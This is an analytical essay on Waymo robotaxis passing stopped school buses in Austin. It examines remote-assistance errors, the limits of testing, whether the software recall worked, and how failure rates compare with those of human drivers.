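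Waymo called the session "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" in a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The company said it was reviewing what it had learned and had already seen "material improvement" since its software update. The later violations show that whatever Waymo learned that day had not yet solved the problem. But if the purpose was to collect data, they don't show that the cars had passed a test and then failed on the road.

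Suppose, though, that the session had been a test and the cars had made no errors. With two cars making one approach every two minutes, there would have been about 240 approaches. The zero-failure calculation would then put the failure rate for approaches like those in the parking lot at no more than about 1.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But the test would have used only seven buses. If these were a random sample of the district's 519, success with all seven would still be consistent, at the same confidence level, with the cars failing with up to 35 per cent of the district's buses. More approaches to the same seven buses would not lower that limit.

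Varying the make of bus and the pattern of its lights is a sensible way to test whether the cameras recognise the signals, but the fault in the recall was in the software's predictions about other road users. To trigger it, a tester would need a bus that seemed about to move, or another priority vehicle that seemed to be waiting. A more realistic session would also have included cars coming out of side streets, as in Atlanta, and other drivers ignoring the bus. The staff who answer queries from the cars would have had to be working as they do on an ordinary morning.

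### The answer from Michigan

One of the later violations happened on 12 January 2026 at about 7:55 in the morning, in daylight, clear weather and on a dry road. A preliminary report from the agency that investigated the Tempe crash, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident. A school bus was travelling west on East Oltorf Street in Austin and had stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The street has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no barrier between them. What happened next was this:

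1. An empty Waymo car, coming the other way, stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane next to it.
3. The Waymo car's software sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove on past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed it.

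Six vehicles, including the Waymo car, passed the bus. Nobody was hit.

School Bus Fleet's headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes beyond the evidence, because NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The worker's answer was wrong, but the failure could lie in at least three places.

At first the software did better than the human drivers around it. It stopped and queried remote assistance about the right fact. But it had detected enough to stop, and the bus's stop arms were still out when it set off again, which raises the question of why a single "No" from a remote assistant in Michigan was enough. Remote assistants only give advice, and the system on the car still does the driving. A second answer would have taken only another half-minute. But software that never accepted a "No" could be stuck for hours opposite a parked school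 bus, which would defeat the purpose of asking.

The worker may have been careless or may have seen a poor picture. NTSB's preliminary report does not describe what was on the screen, how long the worker had to answer or what training Waymo had given. The worker may also have assumed the signals were off because four drivers had just gone past. The question combined whether the object was a school bus with whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean either that it was some other vehicle or that it was a school bus with its lights off. Two separate questions would have shown which mistake the worker was making.

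The arrangement as a whole failed, whichever part was at fault. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the mechanism that produced the behaviour included the car, the question and the worker, and it did not respond to a sufficient reason to wait. It was probably capable of responding, and so weakly responsive, because the car would presumably have stayed where it was if the worker had said "Yes". Weak responsiveness is little reassurance to the parents, who need to know how often the arrangement gives the right result, whichever worker is on shift.

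A test of the software alone would have examined only the first half of this sequence. The car stopped and asked for help, and a tester might well have recorded a pass. Let a be the share of encounters in which the software asks, f the chance that it passes the bus without asking when it should wait, given that it doesn't ask, and e the chance that the worker's answer wrongly sends it on. Then:

failure rate = (1 − a) × f + a × e

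Suppose, for illustration, that the software sends workers a question in 5 per cent of encounters and fails in 0.1 per cent of the others, and that workers answer wrongly 2 per cent of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.195 per cent, and slightly more than half of the failures come from the workers. A test that counted every question as a safe stop would give a rate of 0.095 per cent. Because the software passes on the cases that are difficult for it, even a small share of encounters can produce a large share of the failures.

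To measure e, a tester could add recorded encounters with known answers to the workers' ordinary queue without telling them which ones are tests. If they knew, they might look harder than usual, and the result would have the same weakness as an emissions test on rollers. NHTSA also seems to be investigating more than the vehicle itself. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, defined the system to include related systems "on or off the vehicle" and asked for the criteria that remote workers use and for video of their part in each incident.

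### Stopping and then driving on

In many of these incidents, the car slowed or stopped for the bus and then went on too early. Hafezizadeh said that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, and that some don't stop at all. His comparison fits much of the footage, but so do other explanations:

| Explanation | When the car would have kept waiting |
|---|---|
| It stops briefly for any school bus and then goes, as at a stop sign | Never |
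| It lost track of the lights or the stop arm | If it had kept a clear view of them |
| It judged that it was blocking a priority vehicle | If no such vehicle had seemed to need the space |
| A remote worker wrongly said that the signals were off | If the worker had answered correctly |

All four cases would look the same to someone watching from the pavement, but they are different failures. A car that loses track of the lights has stopped recognising the reason to stop. A car that still registers the lights but moves to clear the way has recognised the reason and acted against it. A car that follows the stop-sign rule may never have registered what makes a school bus special, in which case its stop was no evidence that it responds to reasons.

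For that reason, footage from the bus can show that a violation took place but often not what went wrong. NHTSA asked Waymo for video that also shows the car's planned path and its predictions about other road users. It asked for further views of what the perception and planning software was doing if that video wouldn't be enough to explain a decision. Waymo found the fault behind the recall through this kind of internal analysis in October, after noticing that its cars were passing stopped buses more often.

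A tester without such records could distinguish between the explanations by changing one thing at a time. The tester could keep the bus's signals on throughout and hide the lights from the car for a few seconds, bring another bus up behind the waiting car, or give the remote worker's answer in advance. If the car drives off after five seconds whatever the tester changes, the stop-sign rule is the most likely explanation.

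The test must also last long enough to show whether the car stays stopped. An ordinary braking test with a dummy child requires one response at one moment and ends when the car stops. Near a stopped school bus, the car must keep responding, perhaps for a minute or more, while other things change around it. If the only pass criterion were that the vehicle stops, the car on East Oltorf Street would have passed, as would most of the cars with the recalled software. The legal criterion is better because it also requires drivers to remain stopped.

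### Did the repair work?

By mid-January, the Austin district's count had risen to 24. Education Week (2026) reported that the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January. The NTSB is also examining a 14 January incident involving a bus on a route for children with special needs.

The five violations after 20 November are too few to show how well the repair worked. They happened over about five school weeks, excluding holidays, or about one a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. The underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.3 a week, so the repair might have prevented most violations or none.

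On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete. NHTSA will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the repair failed. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential in its document, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

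The repair could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the two periods differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and NHTSA's inquiry then stayed open for almost a year. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the next 35 weeks of school, for example, most would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about two thirds. The fleet's mileage also matters, since more driving means more encounters with buses.

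The later incidents do refute Waymo's stronger claim, made in December, that its fixes had been sufficient. But the software repair may still have removed the fault it was designed to remove, while cars went on passing buses for other reasons. As far as NTSB has reported, the car on 12 January drove on after a wrong answer, not to clear the way for anyone. It could therefore be true both that Waymo's engineers had fixed the defect and that the district's problem continued.

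Waymo says it has since made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) adds that the company will answer NHTSA's questions. If Waymo is right about the citations, chance is very unlikely to explain their absence. At one violation a week, the probability of having none in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November would be about two in a billion.

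The change may well have been in the cars' ability to respond to school buses. But better instructions for Waymo's remote workers, or routes that avoided bus stops at the busiest times, could also explain the absence of citations. Rerouting would protect children without making the cars any more responsive. A violation leads to a citation only if a camera records it and someone acts on the recording. All the Austin buses have cameras, but the district noticed no violations until it went back through its footage. A city without cameras on its buses could have many violations and no citations.

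### How many buses did the cars meet?

The most important figure for judging responsiveness is how often a car fails when it meets a stopped school bus. Weekly counts don't give this rate, because calculating it also requires the number of encounters. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each vehicle in December 2025. Neither the recall report nor the district's letter includes it, and the conclusion changes greatly depending on the number one assumes.

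The table takes the 24 violations recorded in Austin by mid-January. The last column shows what an equal number of encounters without any violation would establish, as might apply to the months since March:

| Assumed encounters | Failure rate with 24 violations | 95 per cent interval | Upper bound with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.8% | 3.1–7.1% | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.48% | 0.31–0.71% | 0.06% |
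| 50,000 | 0.048% | 0.031–0.071% | 0.006% |

The cars failed in about one of every 21 encounters in the top row, too often to be called reliable, and in about one of every 2,100 in the bottom row.

We can roughly estimate which row is nearest the truth. If Austin had a tenth of the two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in October 2025, and a car met a stopped school bus once every 1,000 miles, there would be 200 encounters a week. Over the 19 weeks of school up to mid-January, that gives about 3,800 encounters and a failure rate of about 0.6 per cent. Both assumptions are guesses, and either could be wrong by a factor of several.

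The intervals are also too narrow because they assume that the encounters are independent. A car that fails at one awkward stop is likely to fail there again the next morning. The intervals also combine several software versions, since the 24 violations happened before, during and after the repair. And an average failure rate of 0.5 per cent could hide a group of cases, such as approaches from a side street, in which the cars fail half the time.

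A count of encounters based on Waymo's logs may omit buses that its software failed to recognise. The district's cameras provide an independent source because they film the vehicles that pass each bus. People could review a sample of that footage and count the Waymo cars that waited and those that didn't, if the cameras keep recordings of lawful behaviour and have a wide enough view.

### Comparison with human drivers

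Human drivers in Austin pass stopped school buses far more often than Waymo's cars do. Hafezizadeh puts the total at a little over 7,000 a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district installed its cameras in 2024. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often people pass school buses.

But there are far more human drivers than robotaxis, so the totals can't show which are better at stopping. In about half a school year, human drivers would have committed about 3,500 violations and Waymo's cars 24, or about 0.7 per cent as many. If Waymo's cars also had 0.7 per cent as many encounters with stopped buses, the two failure rates per encounter were equal. If they had 2 per cent as many encounters, their failure rate was about a third of the human rate, and if they had only 0.2 per cent as many, it was more than three times the human rate.

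Waymo's share of Austin's traffic would be a poor substitute for the missing figure, because school buses run at particular hours on particular streets, and robotaxis may be more or less common at those times and places. A count of violations can also be misleading by itself. In the morning incident on East Oltorf Street, five human drivers and one robotaxi passed the bus, but the preliminary report doesn't say how many drivers waited.

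In Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo says that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. But this figure, like Waymo's other crash statistics, does not count cars that pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

Even with good exposure data, researchers would have to decide which human drivers to compare the cars with. The average includes people who are looking at their phones and people who see the stop arm and decide not to wait. Hafezizadeh attributes some of the fall in violations to fewer repeat offenders, so some people evidently learn to stop after being fined. By contrast, when one robotaxi passes a bus, Waymo is fined, and a single software change can correct every car within two weeks or, like the release of August 2025, make every car worse.
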